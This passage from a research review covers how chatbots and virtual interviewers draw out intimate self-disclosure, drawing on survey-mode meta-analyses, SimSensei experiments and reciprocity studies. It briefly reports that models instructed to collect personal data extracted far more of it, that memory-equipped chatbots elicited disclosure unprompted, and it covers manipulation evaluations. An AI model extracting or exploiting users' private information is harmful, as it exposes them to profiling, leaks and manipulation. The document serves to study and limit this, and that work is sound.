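# AI systems that draw out intimate disclosure: the evidence, how to test for it and how to limit it

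## What it means for an AI to draw out intimate disclosure

Self-disclosure is telling another party something about oneself. People now disclose a great deal to chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, from job titles to medical histories and marital troubles. How a chatbot asks, answers and remembers can change how much a person tells it. Psychologists, privacy researchers and AI companies have begun to study how strong that influence is, where it comes from and how to limit it.

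In an invented exchange, a woman tells a chatbot that she wakes at three every night and asks how to stay asleep. The chatbot suggests a fixed bedtime and less coffee, then asks what she thinks about while she lies awake. She says she thinks about things at home. The chatbot replies that this sounds lonely and asks whether anyone at home knows she is up. She answers that her husband moved into the spare room in March, that she expects the marriage to end, and that she has told nobody.

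### Elicited, volunteered and inferred

Her waking at three is volunteered disclosure, because she brought it up to get help, without being led to it. The news about her marriage looks like elicitation, meaning conduct by the AI that makes a person disclose more than they otherwise would. If she had said only that the house has felt empty since March, a model could still have guessed at a separation. That would be inference, which means working out a personal fact the person never stated.

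A transcript alone can't establish elicitation, because the definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Perhaps she came to talk about her husband and used the insomnia to bring him up. To show elicitation, a researcher needs to compare her group with similar people whose chatbot skips the follow-up questions, and find that the groups disclose different amounts. Whether she told the chatbot too much is a separate question. Excess disclosure is personal information beyond what the person's own request needs. Her husband's name would be excess here, but the separation may not be, because it may be the reason she can't sleep.

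Counts of personal information in everyday chats have the same problem. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They describe this information as volunteered, but they discarded the chatbot's replies and analysed only the users' messages, so the figure combines what people offered with anything the chatbot's questions drew out.

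A model can infer personal details without the person's cooperation. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that request, a model can guess her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users explicitly described themselves and gave the rest to a freely downloadable model. On weighted F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It also misclassified half of the women as men, so a profile made this way can be wrong even when it sounds certain.

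Researchers define "inference" differently. Monteiro and colleagues use the word only for conclusions that go beyond the stated facts. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports a mean of nine inferred attributes per conversation across 240 synthetic conversations, but that total includes details such as age and marital status, which speakers tended to state plainly and which are disclosures under the narrower definition.

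A chatbot can also elicit disclosure by acting on a guess about the user. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) ran 80 sessions with each of 300 simulated users (language models that play people with set facts), who talked to support chatbots with or without a memory of earlier sessions. The simulated users gave away exact personal facts about equally often in their opening messages, in 21.2% of messages with memory and 20.5% without. After the chatbot had replied, they did so in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without. The chatbots with memory asked fewer open questions. They took an earlier hint for granted, for instance that the user works changing shifts, and the user confirmed it and added a detail. Nobody had instructed the chatbots to gather information. So, at least among simulated users, a chatbot can elicit disclosure without asking a question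 or intending to. A pilot with eight people pointed the same way, which gives the method some support, but the pilot was very small.

### Breadth and depth

The usual terms for describing how much someone discloses come from social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973 to explain how people become close. They pictured personality as an onion, with a public self on the outside, a private core, and layers that get tougher towards the centre. According to First Look's *Social Penetration Theory*, a textbook summary, closeness develops only gradually, from superficial to intimate exchange, as each person weighs what disclosure brings now and may bring later.

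The theory describes two dimensions of disclosure, breadth and depth. Breadth is how much of a person's life the disclosure covers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the variety of topics, the detail within each and the time spent on each. Depth is how personal or intimate the information is. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* places deep emotions at the innermost layer, particularly negative ones such as fear and distress. When the woman with insomnia moved from sleep to her marriage, her disclosure became slightly broader and much deeper. She made this move within three messages, with a program she had no relationship with, which doesn't fit well with the gradual progress the theory describes. Altman and Taylor were writing about people who would meet again, so experiments are needed to test whether disclosure to chatbots follows the same order.

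*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels of depth in a benchmark of how chatbots respond to a person's earlier disclosures. The examples below paraphrase lines the researchers generated for simulated users.

| Level | What the person tells | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D0, no disclosure | Small talk and routine remarks | They might get a latte while it's quiet |
| D1, public | Facts that cost nothing to share | They are looking over sketches for a device casing |
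| D2, preferences | Tastes, habits, routines | They love the feel of a prototype in the hand |
| D3, personal meaning | Experiences, relationships and values that matter to them | They want a promotion but can't tell if they want the spotlight or just the control |
| D4, emotional vulnerability | Fear, shame, regret, and anything else that leaves them exposed | Their chest tightens before they send work off, and they feel like a fraud |

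Disclosures on the same topic can fall at different levels. For romance, a person's relationship status is D1, the qualities they value in a partner are D2, what closeness means to them is D3, and an insecurity or conflict in the relationship is D4.

A language model grades each message by judging whether the person discloses information, thoughts or feelings, and whether each of these is shallow or deep. A message with none of them counts as D1, and one with only shallow disclosure as D2. One deep element makes it D3, and two or more make it D4. This rule doesn't distinguish D0 from D1, so Kwok and colleagues produce their D0 small talk separately and leave it ungraded. Messages at D3 are also hard to produce on request. When they had a model write messages for a target level, with up to twelve attempts at each, the grader accepted every message meant as D4 but only 76.2% of those meant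 as D3. A different grading model accepted 71.0% at D3.

A more serious limitation, for anyone worried about misuse, is that depth measures intimacy, not potential damage. A person who states a stigmatised diagnosis without expressing any feeling scores no higher than D3. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) sent the query "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbot sites to study what they expose about their users. That query would probably score near the bottom, yet it combines a health concern with a hint of location. Scores from different studies are also not interchangeable. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) grades from 0 to 3, and its 3 covers mental health struggles and strong shame, roughly what D4 covers in the other scheme.

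### Capability and propensity

Psychologists call people who are unusually good at getting others to talk "openers", and Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues suggest that a responsive, agreeable chatbot can have the same effect. Such a chatbot's capability, which is what it can do when someone instructs or trains it to, is separate from its propensity, which is what it does by default. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines capability more strictly, saying that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try".

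A model may be able to draw out personal disclosure but rarely try to. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), 502 people chatted with versions of three freely available models. With ordinary instructions, the models rarely asked for personal data, and most participants gave them almost none. The same models obtained significantly more when they were instructed to collect it. A chatbot could also try often and have little ability, for example by asking for the user's salary and relationship status at every turn, so clumsily that people end the chat.

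Research on manipulation, a related problem, gives further reason to measure the two separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. *CogManip* (2026) compares many models on their tendency to manipulate. Four of the five models that rank highest on a general leaderboard also have the highest manipulation scores. The exception is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, second on the leaderboard, so a model can have strong general ability without the same tendency to manipulate. Neither paper measured disclosure, so these findings may not apply to it.

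The two quantities also have different shapes. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change around that point, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is wrong for propensities, where too much can be as bad as too little. They let θ stand for the strength of the tendency and multiply two such curves:

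P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is now likely only when the tendency lies in a band between b₁ and b₂ (A scales the peak to 1). Asking personal questions fits this shape well. A symptom checker fails at its job if it never asks whether a patient has thought of suicide, and a recipe assistant fails if it asks about the cook's marriage. The right amount of asking depends on the task, and a limit that pushed personal questions towards zero would make the symptom checker worse. Nobody seems to have measured the band for elicitation, though. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried their method on four tendencies, such as risk aversion, and the battery from Romero and colleagues extends the list to 28, none of which is a tendency to seek personal information.

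Zhan and colleagues turned three models into data collectors by changing their instructions. All three would have passed a test of default behaviour. A test of capability alone, however, might fail any fluent model, including models that don't draw out private information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already treats capability and default behaviour as separate sources of risk, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

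### Uses and harms

Clinicians spend years learning to draw out disclosures like the one about the failing marriage. Screening for depression or abuse depends on patients saying what they would rather not, and *Better Data from AI Users* points to research on using self-disclosure to find and treat psychological distress. People who want support often need a question or two before they can say what is wrong. Research interviewers also need candid answers, and a chatbot that can get such answers could interview far more people than a human team.

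Most of the harms come from what happens to the record afterwards. A company can use it to build a profile and sell advertising. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced personalised advertisements based on the content of conversations. Zaman and Garimella report that a court has ordered a company to keep its logs, and their contents may then come out in a lawsuit. Hackers may steal the records, and anyone who learns of a secret, such as an affair or a debt, can use it for blackmail.

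Another worry is persuasion aimed at a person's known weak points, but the evidence on tailoring is mixed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues contrast a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with 2025 work by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found only small effects from personalisation. Unlike the other harms, dependence requires no leak or bad actor. Kwok and colleagues cite research that links heavier chatbot use with loneliness and emotional dependence, though this could be because lonely people turn to chatbots more.

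How much this should worry people depends first on the size of the effect. If the woman with insomnia would have told a web form or a helpful stranger the same thing, the chatbot has added little beyond a record. The cause also matters, because each explanation calls for a different remedy. She may have spoken because she believed no human was listening, because the chatbot sounded sympathetic, or because it asked one question after another. Any limit also needs a measure that can separate elicitation from ordinary talkativeness, in both simulated users and real people, well enough for a company or a regulator to act on it. Whether to call the capability "dangerous" depends largely on the size of the effect, its cause and how well it can be measured.

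## Experiments on who people believe is listening

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) traces to a 1963 paper the idea that people would tell an impartial machine things they'd be ashamed to tell a person. One of the first uses of computers in assessment was a psychiatric interview. The usual explanation is fear of judgement. A patient who admits to heavy drinking has to see the doctor react, whereas a computer has no opinion of him. If that is right, a chatbot needs no conversational skill to draw out more than a person would, as long as users expect nobody to think less of them.

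Replacing a person with a computer changes at least four things, though, and many studies change several of them together. The person may become anonymous, meaning that nobody can connect the answers with a name. There may be no interviewer in the room. There may be no face to look at. And the person may believe that the listener is a machine, so that no human is taking in the answers as they come. Everyday situations combine these in different ways:

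| Situation | Identifiable? | Interviewer present? | Face? | Believes a human is listening? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment with a doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a helpline, no name given | No | On the line | No | Yes |
| Unsigned paper questionnaire | No | No | No | Not at the time |
| Animated interviewer, described as software | No | No | Animated | No |
| The same interviewer, described as a puppet with a human operator | No | No | Animated | Yes |
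| Chatbot used through a named account | Yes | No | Usually not | Usually not |

*It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, distinguishes "mere presence", having another person in the room, from "mere belief", thinking that someone is evaluating the answers as they come. It describes a survey technique from 1992 that removes the belief but keeps the presence. The interviewer reads a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will open the envelope later.

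### Computer forms against interviews and paper

Weisband and Kiesler pooled 39 experiments, published between 1969 and 1994, that compared a computer form with a paper form or a face-to-face interview. People disclosed more on the computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (the typical spread between individuals), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.39. If disclosure follows a bell curve, the average computer user disclosed more than about 63% of the comparison group. The results varied between experiments by more than chance would explain, and without six outliers the average effect falls to 0.21.

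The computer's effect depended heavily on what it replaced. It was 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews but only 0.20 compared with paper forms. Paper forms have no interviewer either, so most of the computer's advantage over interviews probably comes from removing the interviewer. The effect was also larger for sensitive questions, such as those about mental health or crime (0.35), than for other questions (0.16).

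The effect got smaller over the years. It was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982, 0.28 from 1983 to 1986 and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, and studies from 1992 to 1994 found a significantly smaller effect than those from the previous period. The decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. Students, who presumably knew computers better than most people, showed no smaller effect than other adults, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that people had learned what a computer can do with their answers. Computer forms may also have come to look like paper ones, with boxes to tick where people once typed commands, and so felt more like a test.

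In 1998, Turner, Ku and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,690 respondents in a national survey of adolescent males in the United States. They randomly assigned respondents to a paper questionnaire or to audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, in which respondents hear recorded questions through headphones and enter their answers on a computer. Estimates of heavily stigmatised behaviour, including sex between males, injecting drugs and sexual contact with people who inject drugs, were at least three times as high in the computer group. The two groups answered very similarly about less stigmatised behaviour, according to Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998).

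Neither group had to give answers to an interviewer, so the absence of one can't explain this difference. Laura Lindberg, one of the researchers, told Education Week that respondents may expect fewer people to read an answer stored in a computer than one on paper. These behaviours are uncommon, so a threefold difference may come from a fairly small number of respondents.

Pooled results show a much smaller effect. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 comparisons of computer and paper questionnaires, covering more than 125,000 people. The odds of disclosure were 1.19 times as high on a computer as on paper. If 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 11.7% would admit to it on a computer. Among the American samples, the predicted odds ratio was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when others were taking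 the test nearby. Recorded questions made no difference. Over time, the predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that the novelty of computers wore off and that web surveys then revived the effect, but this is a guess.

Other analyses found little or no effect. *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* covers 51 studies and 16,700 people. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* reports an effect of 0.01 across measures of social desirability, personality and psychological symptoms. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. A social desirability scale detects people who make themselves look good by agreeing with statements such as "I never regret my decisions". Answering that honestly carries little risk, whereas admitting to cocaine use could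 have consequences. This can't be the whole explanation, because psychological symptoms also carry stigma, and the analysis that found the 0.01 effect included more than 16,000 people who had answered questions about them.

Using a computer can reduce disclosure. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* describes a 1996 study of 368 adolescents, who reported more drug use, sexual activity, crime and abuse on paper than on school computers. Those who sat very close to other students at the computers reported least, presumably because they thought a neighbour could read the screen. If so, their disclosure depended on whether they thought anyone could see their answers, and using a computer did not in itself reassure them.

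More admissions do not always mean more accurate answers. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a few studies that checked answers against university records, infections or drug tests, and in those the methods that drew more admissions were also more accurate. They also cite work from 2012 in which anonymous respondents reported more undesirable behaviour, but less accurately, perhaps because nobody could hold them to account.

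### Whether a face makes people more guarded

There is less evidence about faces. In 2001 the psychologist Adam Joinson compared people who typed to each other from separate rooms with people who talked face to face. The ones typing felt more anonymous and disclosed more, as Gratch and colleagues summarise it. That comparison removes the partner's presence along with the face, but Joinson also found that people typing to each other disclosed more when they couldn't see each other than when they could. (Researchers disagree about whether online conversation between people increases disclosure in general.)

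*Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018) cites a 2006 experiment in which people disclosed more in interviews by voice alone than in interviews with voice and face. An artificial face may also reduce disclosure. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment in which a computer "counsellor" questioned people through either a talking face on the screen or plain text, and people revealed less to the face.

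A virtual interviewer's nods and kind remarks might help people open up, but its face might also remind them of an audience. To find out how believing they are talking to a machine affects what people disclose, researchers had to keep the face the same and change only who or what people thought controlled it.

### Software or a hidden operator

In 2014 Gratch, Lucas and colleagues did this with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who interviews people aloud. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. The interview began with easy questions, such as where people came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with something cheerful, such as what they were most proud of. The interviewer nodded, asked for more detail and said she was sorry to hear about troubles. According to *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), she also asked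 what people felt guilty about and which event they wished they could erase from memory.

The experiment varied both what controlled the interviewer and what participants were told about it. For some participants, software ran the interviewer. For others, a hidden operator in another room decided when she spoke and nodded and whether she followed up, using the same library of questions and reactions. Regardless of which was in control, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to be told either that artificial intelligence was holding the conversation or that the interviewer was like a puppet and a colleague next door could see and hear everything. Some participants therefore believed they were alone with a program while a person was listening, and others believed a colleague was listening when nobody was. All participants were promised anonymity, and nobody else was in the room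 with them.

Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires on how much they had feared the interviewer's bad opinion, how far they tend to present themselves in a flattering light (impression management), and how easy the system was to use. The average scores were:

| Measure | Told it was software | Told it was a human | Software in control | Human in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
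| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Ease of use | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

People who believed they were talking to software reported less fear (p = .03) and less impression management (p = .05) than those who believed a person was operating it. Whether a person was actually in control made no significant difference to either. This fits the explanation that people hold back for fear of being judged, because that fear depends on whether they believe a person is listening, even if they are wrong.

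Participants rated the version with a human operator as clearly easier to use, since the software made more mistakes, but this difference did not change how much they feared being judged. This helps to rule out another explanation, that the two versions were too alike for actual control to affect anything.

People's beliefs about who is listening have a moderate effect, 0.37 standard deviations for impression management. The paper reports 0.75 for fear, but its means and test statistic imply about 0.38.

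Both measures are self-reports, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked an objective measure of disclosure. The journal version of the study partly fills this gap. Abrams reports that video analysis showed more intense signs of sadness on the faces of people who thought only a computer was present. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* adds that these people also disclosed more openly. The facial evidence is useful because few people control their expressions as carefully as their answers on a questionnaire.

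The main comparisons use about 145 of the 239 people. The researchers excluded sessions in which the system failed or the operator learned what the participant had heard, and they excluded participants who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Excluding people for what they believed can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, if those excluded from one group differ from those excluded from the other. The result for impression management also warrants caution because it is right at the usual threshold for significance.

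The human in the puppet story was a stranger listening from another room, and one participant complained, "I don't even know these people." A doctor who sits in plain view and has a reason to ask might inhibit people less. Every participant talked to the same virtual human, and the experiment compared two beliefs about her. It had no human interviewer, so it did not test the claim Abrams makes, writing for the university, that patients disclose more willingly to virtual humans than to real ones.

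### Against a checklist and a psychologist

The same research group later compared a virtual interviewer with the health assessment form that US service members complete after a deployment. The form goes into their military medical record, and many worry that they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to psychological symptoms. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) used the form's three questions on the core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. They recruited 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan, and 24 of them answered the questions in three ways.

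These 24 people reported an average of 0.25 out of three symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymised computer version and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. The last figure was significantly higher than the other two. The two forms did not differ reliably, as they should if people were hiding symptoms to protect their careers, but a sample of 24 could easily miss a moderate difference. A larger study in 2011 found two to four times as many symptoms on anonymous forms, but its anonymous results came only from people who had volunteered to fill in the form, while the comparison results came from the wider group.

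Another problem was that the questions were worded differently. The form had a yes-or-no question about an experience that was "frightening, horrible, or upsetting", while the interviewer invited people to talk about any bad dreams or memories. In a second study, with 126 serving and former members of the military, Lucas and colleagues therefore used the interviewer's wording on the anonymised form too. People reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a narrower gap that was not statistically significant (p = .08). The gap was clear only among people who scored below the median on a separate questionnaire about post-traumatic stress. They reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. People above the median reported almost the same number either way.

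The researchers suggest that the interviewer may catch people who conceal symptoms on questionnaires. A more mundane possibility is that someone with mild symptoms answers "no" on a form but mentions an occasional bad dream when invited to talk, which the people coding the interview would count as a "yes". Everyone had also completed the anonymised form before the interview, so the form may have reminded them of things to say.

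Participants believed that no human was listening in both the anonymised form and the interview, so that belief can't explain the gap in disclosure between them. Lucas and colleagues credit rapport, which the interviewer built with follow-up questions, nods and sympathy. They didn't test a version of the interviewer without these behaviours, so the study can't separate the effect of rapport from that of an open question. If they are right, a friendly manner increases disclosure beyond the effect of feeling unobserved, and today's chatbots offer both.

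A human expert can draw out more disclosure than a virtual interviewer. Yokotani and colleagues had 55 Japanese university students go through one mental health interview with a virtual woman and another with a male clinical psychologist, in random order. The students felt far more rapport with the psychologist and told him more about past depression and about anxiety, especially social anxiety. They disclosed about the same amount about alcohol problems in both interviews. Four students with signs of an eating disorder were exceptions. One told the virtual interviewer that her periods had stopped but did not tell the psychologist. Another reported binge eating more than twice a week to the virtual interviewer but only once in six months to the psychologist.

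This study can't show whether people prefer to discuss bodily shame with a machine and sadness with a human, because the two interviewers differed in other ways. The psychologist was a man and the virtual interviewer a woman, so students may have avoided talking about bodily shame with him because of his sex. He also used a longer and more thorough interview, which by itself could explain why he heard more about depression and anxiety. In earlier studies that Yokotani and colleagues cite, people did disclose more stigmatised behaviour to machines. They reported more binge drug use, prostitution and unprotected sex to a text-based program than to an interviewer in person, and more alcohol abuse and low mood to an automated voice than to an expert on the telephone.

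### When nobody is listening, or seems to be

None of these interviewers used a large language model. SimSensei chose from a fixed library of questions, and the Japanese system worked through a standard diagnostic interview. A modern chatbot responds to what the person has just said, which could increase rapport or make the chatbot seem more like somebody with an opinion. Believing that the partner is a machine may also have a drawback, since people in a Freiburg study felt less close to a partner labelled as AI.

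A more basic difference is that users' belief that only software is listening may now be false, and they partly know it. Companies store chats, and staff, courts or hackers may read them later. In the 2014 experiment, participants who believed they were talking to software were no more guarded when a person was secretly in control, which shows that the belief doesn't have to be true to make people more open. So a company whose employees read conversations could benefit from the same openness as one whose employees never do, as long as users don't think about it. Weisband and Kiesler anticipated this in 1996, writing that if people have an illusion of privacy at a computer, the world has found "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information from people".

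Whether people would hold back if they remembered that their chats are stored depends on which they fear more, a listener's immediate reaction or what may happen to the record later. Several results suggest that the immediate reaction matters more. Respondents with the sealed envelopes knew that someone would eventually read their answers. The National Guard members knew that the researchers were recording them on video, and their only assurance was that the recordings would not leave the research team. They still told the virtual interviewer more than they put on an anonymised form. By contrast, the students in the school computer room faced a visible risk from a classmate at the next screen, and those sitting closest to others reported least.

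This evidence is indirect. The envelopes and the recordings also came with a researcher's promise of confidentiality, which a user of a commercial chatbot may not have or may not believe. A direct test would give all participants the same chatbot, tell half that it deletes the conversation and half that employees may read it, and compare what the two groups disclose. None of the survey or virtual-interviewer experiments did this.

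The effect may also change as people get used to a system. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who talked repeatedly to a virtual human became more concerned with making a good impression, while patients who used a text-based system became less concerned. Most chatbots are text-based, so if that result holds for them, users would become less guarded the more they use them.

Weisband and Kiesler doubted whether simply reminding people that someone may read what they type would limit disclosure. In an unpublished experiment by Kiesler and others, a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way an interviewer in the room did. In a 1986 study, computer scientists, who presumably knew better than most what a computer can store, disclosed even more on a computer than other people did.

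## Experiments on reciprocity and the order of questions

A friendly manner, like that of the virtual interviewer in the National Guard study, might lead people to tell a machine more. So might two other behaviours that researchers have long experimented with. One uses reciprocity, the tendency to answer a disclosure with one of similar intimacy, so the machine says something about itself before it asks a question. The other is escalation, in which the machine asks mild questions before intimate ones. Both ideas come from research on how strangers get to know each other.

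### How strangers become close

In 1994 the psychologists Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller pooled the research on disclosure and liking. They found that people tend to like those who disclose intimate things, disclose more to those they already like, and like someone more after disclosing to them. If all three happen in one conversation, each disclosure makes the next more likely. In many of the older experiments, participants exchanged written statements with a confederate, someone secretly working for the researchers, so the disclosure they were answering was often scripted even though it came from a human.

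In 1997, Arthur Aron and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure now known as "fast friends". Two strangers spend 45 minutes answering up to 36 questions, in three sets that grow more intimate, and both answer each question. Pairs who did this felt closer afterwards than pairs who made small talk. The procedure combines reciprocity with escalation, so this result doesn't show how much each contributes.

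A partner's reactions matter too. In *Intimacy as an interpersonal process*, Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998) used diaries that people filled in after social interactions to test a model in which intimacy depends on how responsive the partner seems as well as on what the two disclose. Reciprocity may be stronger in text than face to face. Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock predicted in *From Perception to Behavior* that people who type to each other find a partner's first disclosure more intimate than they would in person, and so disclose something more intimate in reply.

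### A computer that describes its own hardware

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether reciprocity and escalation work when the partner is a computer. The computer had no face or voice and asked people questions in text, moving from casual to very intimate ones. In one version, it gave a fact about itself before each question. For example, it said that it could run at 266 MHz but rarely got used to its full potential because most people never need such speeds. Then it asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life.

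People disclosed more when the computer gave these facts, and also when the questions went from mild to intimate. According to Park's *Effects of Self-disclosing Agents*, the amount people disclosed differed between Moon's groups by a factor of two to three. That is very large compared with the modest effects of switching from paper to a computer. In a second experiment, Moon found evidence that an intimate exchange can change how consumers behave in later interactions. If so, a company could gain more than information from such an exchange.

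Park objects that this was hardly self-disclosure. The text referred to "this computer" in the third person, so people may have thought somebody else was describing the machine. Facts about weight and processing speed are unlike what people disclose about themselves, and each one reminded the participant that the machine had no self. Another possible explanation for the effect is that a remark about unused potential helped people think of something to write, whether or not they felt they owed the computer an answer. The remark introduced the theme of disappointment just before the question about it.

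The "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it, would help explain Moon's result. Reeves and Nass (1996) introduce the theory with an experiment in which people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they would spare a person's feelings. People have also given more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. If such reactions are automatic, it matters little that the computer spoke in the third person.

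Later tests of the theory disagree. *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior* (Kang and Gratch, 2014) cites a 2009 experiment in which people rated a virtual human more positively when it asked them for the rating than when they filled in a paper questionnaire. But Evelien Heyselaar did not find the effect when repeating the politeness experiment with desktop computers in 2023, and suggested that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. This result makes Moon's figures a poor guide to what would happen today, but it doesn't show that reciprocity fails with chatbots, which are far more social than desktop computers.

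### Machines that speak in the first person

Park tried to remove the problems with Moon's design. A hundred students at two universities in Seoul chatted with Clora, an animated woman who spoke of herself as "I" and described human-like experiences. Some students read shallow disclosures from her, about films and web surfing, and others read deep ones. In one deep disclosure, she said she had forgotten to hand in a friend's documents and lied about the reason. The friend had lost three months' work on a competition entry, and Clora still hadn't confessed. Park also varied the average length of these messages, from about 94 characters to 354. The students then chose three topics from a list of 15 and wrote about them.

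Students who read Clora's deep messages wrote more intimate ones themselves, scoring 4.58 on a seven-point scale compared with about 4.0 for the others. Students who read long messages wrote about 195 characters per topic, compared with about 150 for those who read short ones. But the deep messages made students like Clora less, trust her less and expect less closeness with her in future, presumably because confessing one's guilt to a stranger seems odd. This contradicts the idea that a machine's disclosure works by making people like the machine. Students unsure how personal to be may instead have taken Clora's messages as examples of what the task required.

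Kang and Gratch used a virtual interviewer with a recorded human voice. They recruited 171 people in Los Angeles, who answered ten questions that began with their age and home town and ended with guilt, hurt feelings and sex. For one group, the interviewer talked about itself before every question. It said, for instance, that newer technology would probably replace it within a year or two. For another group it did this before only the first three questions, and for a third group it described each coming question instead. The average scores were:

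| Measure | Talked about itself before all ten questions | Before the first three only | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of medium intimacy | 33.2 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Embarrassment | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Sense of being with someone | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Kang and Gratch emphasise the gap between the first two groups and suggest that people match their partner's level of disclosure. Matching doesn't explain why people disclosed more to an interviewer that never talked about itself than to one that did so three times and stopped. Perhaps the interviewer seemed to withdraw just as the questions became harder. The gap was much smaller between an interviewer that kept talking about itself and one that never did, which is the comparison that matters most for elicitation.

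Kang and Gratch found no significant effect on highly intimate disclosure, which they attribute to a single session in which the interviewer never responded to what people said. When the interviewer was an animated figure on the screen, people disclosed most if it talked about itself, and the score rose to 49.3 if it also nodded at the right moments, but when it was only a voice, they disclosed most if it didn't talk about itself. People rated the interviewer that never talked about itself as the most likable, as Park's results would suggest. Each of the nine combinations had only 19 participants, though, and the researchers tested more than a dozen outcomes, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

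Findings on chatbots are just as mixed. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites research in which a self-disclosing chatbot led users to share deeper thoughts and emotions over time, a result Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues reported in 2020, but also an experiment in which a chatbot's deep disclosures failed to create intimacy. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the 98 participants in a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho and colleagues gained as much, emotionally and psychologically, from disclosing to a chatbot as to a human partner, and the gains came from talking about feelings rather than facts. That experiment did not test whether a chatbot's own disclosures draw out more, but it helps to explain why people might go on disclosing to a machine once they have started.

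*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* reports a 2026 trial which suggests that a chatbot's disclosures have to fit the user to be reciprocated. The researchers analysed data from 170 people who discussed worries about work with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot could make generic remarks, such as that it had felt the same. Another had an invented life story in which it had faced and overcome a problem like the user's. With the life story, users made a deep disclosure in 62% of their replies to a deep disclosure by the chatbot, and in 25% of their other replies. With generic remarks, the figures were 43% and 45%, so there was no sign of reciprocity.

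These percentages don't prove that the life story caused deeper disclosure. A chatbot may tell its most personal stories when the conversation is already personal, in which case the user's next message would probably be personal anyway. Users in the life-story group also chose their chatbot from five characters, which may have made them more willing to talk. The rapport ratings, which come from a randomised comparison, also favour the life story. A chatbot that made generic remarks built only slightly more rapport than one that made none.

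### Favours, reasons and the order of questions

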